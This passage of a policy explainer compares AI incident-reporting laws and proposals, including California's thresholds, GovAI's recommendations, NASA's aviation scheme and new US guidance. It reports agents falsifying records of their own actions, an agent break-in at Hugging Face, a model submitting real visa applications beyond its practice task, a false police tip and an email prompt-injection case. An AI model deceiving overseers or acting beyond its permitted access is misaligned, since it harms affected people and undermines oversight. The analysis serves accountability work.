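None of the three laws in the table would cover the case of the patient who nearly went home with an undetected bleed. Article 73 covers only actual harm, and the patient was not harmed. If the article had already applied and the patient had suffered brain damage, the tool's provider would have had to report it. The two American laws cover only frontier developers, so they would probably not apply to the supplier of a tool for reading head scans.

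Even a frontier developer does not have to report most near misses. California's clause on loss of control does not apply if a model escapes its developer's control but staff stop it before anyone is hurt. The clause on deception can cover an event before it does harm, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It also excludes tests designed to provoke such deception.

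At a hearing in August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. The deception clause might have applied, since METR found that agents had falsified records of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the state would also have had to conclude that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

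OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. But the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any developers were complying with the state's law. An absence of reports could mean that no event has met the threshold or that companies are not reporting events that have.

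### Seven proposals for better reporting

GovAI makes seven recommendations. The table sets each beside the gap it would fill and a difficulty it would have to overcome.

| Recommendation | Gap | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make reporting of near misses mandatory | Most current duties begin only after harm | Someone has to decide which close calls count |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Some of the worst known cases happened in tests | Reports may reveal details of unreleased models |
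| Require independent investigations of serious events | Companies now choose what outsiders may examine | Investigators need access to confidential systems |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | A victim may not know which company to contact | It works only if most developers take part |
| Specify what data developers must keep | Companies can discard evidence that investigators need | Long storage costs money and can threaten privacy |
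| Test safe harbours for early, honest reports | Companies fear that others will use their reports against them | Careless companies may escape penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | A company can report a failure without changing anything | Companies may have to reveal useful information to competitors |

The burden of reporting depends mostly on where regulators set the threshold for near misses. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day and do something slightly outside their instructions in one task out of 10,000. The developer would have to send 100 reports a day if every case counted, but only one a day if regulators required reports for just the most serious 1%.

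Even the larger number would be manageable. NASA received an average of 408 reports per working day in 2023, and handled them by reading them all briefly and analysing only some in depth. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Combining the two would let people report puzzling minor events without requiring companies to report all of them.

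Legal liability is a more serious obstacle. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that an honest report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Other developers need this information to prevent a similar event, but a prosecutor or plaintiff could use it against the company. A company that expects this has a reason to write as little as possible.

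A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who report under certain conditions will not face some of the usual penalties. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. One objection is that a company could run a dangerous test, report the result and avoid responsibility.

The FAA's conditions suggest how to limit that risk. A safe harbour for AI could exclude deliberate violations, repeat offenders and events that have already done serious harm. It could also leave victims free to sue using other evidence. These limits would make the safe harbour less attractive to companies, but it would still protect the reports most useful for prevention, which describe a failure before it hurts anyone.

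A reporting system for AI agents would also need analysts to read urgent reports in much less than the five working days that NASA's analysts may take. OpenAI's staff found their agents' message board on 27 June 2026, so under the FAA's 10-day limit a report would have been due by 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. If analysts had then taken five working days to read it, they could have finished on 14 July, a day after the break-in ended.

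Protecting commercial secrets can make it easier to collect reports but harder to pass on what they contain. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law and directs state agencies to take care with trade secrets, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). This may encourage companies to be more open with the state, which can share the reports with other parts of government, but other developers and the hospitals or councils that use their models may learn nothing.

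NASA removes names from the reports it shares, which hides who was involved because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, so anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had run a test involving 1,200 agents, even if the report didn't name it. An AI reporting system could publish the cause and the remedy but leave out details of the model, or combine several cases in one warning.

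Developers could also share lessons with each other directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they carried out or used the agreement. An arrangement between developers also leaves out organisations that only use the models.

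### The US government's plans

The federal government began work on incident reporting in October 2026. On 4 October President Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has until 1 February 2027 to make recommendations. A few days later Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live website during tests, after the practice form it was supposed to use failed to load.

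The task force responded that reporting such incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which summarises other outlets' coverage, notes that the announcement came with no penalties and no stated way to monitor compliance. On 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The October announcement is therefore better understood as political pressure than as a law with a definite threshold and deadline.

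The task force has put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. It is also considering independent checks on companies' claims. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, has suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government keeps the power to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

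On 16 October the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

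These definitions cover much more than California's law. The visa applications appear to fit the first one even though they injured nobody, and a test that staff stopped just in time could fit the second. But the definitions leave out actions caused by an attacker. If an email with hidden instructions makes an AI assistant reveal confidential data, as in the EchoLeak case, that is not primarily a control incident.

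The agencies ask companies to notify affected organisations, share timelines and transcripts with them, and meet legal reporting duties. They also invite voluntary reports of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the National Security Agency. But the practices do not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve that protection. This is sensible legal advice, but it could leave other organisations with less to learn from.

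An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices neglect the affected organisations. According to the article, about half of roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. In one, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not detect it for 72 days. In another, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened.

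A reporting deadline may do little about such delays. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of an incident. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police in early October, within about two weeks of finding the tip, so it could have met the same deadline, had it applied, even though the police waited more than two months. Regulators that want faster warnings also need to know how quickly companies detect incidents, and could test this by planting test incidents.

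NIST is also planning a group in which organisations would exchange lessons about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. More than 400 people took part in the workshop that led to this plan. Such a group could do some of what NASA's newsletter does for pilots, if members are willing to describe their own failures.

### Do reporting systems reduce harm?

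A reporting system can receive many reports without making anyone safer. The evidence from aviation is strong for the early steps and becomes weaker for those closer to improved safety.

| Step | Evidence from aviation |
|---|---|
| People send reports | More than 2.3 million since 1976 |
| Analysts warn those who can act | More than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports |
| Recipients reply | Replies to between 24% and 36% of alerts each year from 1999 to 2006 |
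| Practice changes | Individual examples, such as the larger X at Los Angeles airport |
| Fewer people are hurt | No direct measurement |

The reply rates come from old ASRS figures and may have changed. They also do not show exactly how often anyone acted, because an airport could fix a hazard without replying, or reply without fixing it. NASA has no authority to make anyone correct a problem.

NASA says the system also contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit at critical moments, but acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so it is uncertain how much the system contributed. Woodier's review similarly found only limited evidence that learning from near misses had improved safety outside healthcare.

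Another kind of reporting, which makes a company's performance public, has more direct evidence behind it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after mining companies had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a case in which AI companies reduced the differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit made them public. In both cases, outsiders could see the results and put pressure on the companies.

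Public pressure requires naming companies, which can discourage them from reporting mistakes candidly. Mining companies had a reason to improve because their names were attached to the numbers. Pilots, however, are willing to describe their mistakes to NASA because it removes their names. An AI reporting system that published every near miss with the company's name would probably receive fewer honest accounts, but if it kept everything confidential, companies would feel little pressure to fix known dangers. One solution is to name the companies involved in incidents that did serious harm and collect reports of near misses in confidence.

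For AI, most of the available evidence concerns whether reports exist. The databases contain thousands of cases but do not show how many organisations changed a procedure after reading one. In a clear example of a lesson passing between companies, Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found incidents it had missed. Anthropic did this because OpenAI's announcement was public and Anthropic ran similar tests, not because a reporting law required it.

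The organisers of a reporting system could collect better evidence by following up their warnings. Suppose they tell 200 hospitals that one version of a scan-reading tool misses thin bleeds. Of the 120 that reply, 60 use that version and 45 of those have changed how they check its results. The organisers would know that at least 15 hospitals still had to act and that 80 had not answered. They could call those 95 first, and later ask the 45 to test their new procedure on old scans with known bleeds to see whether staff now catch them.
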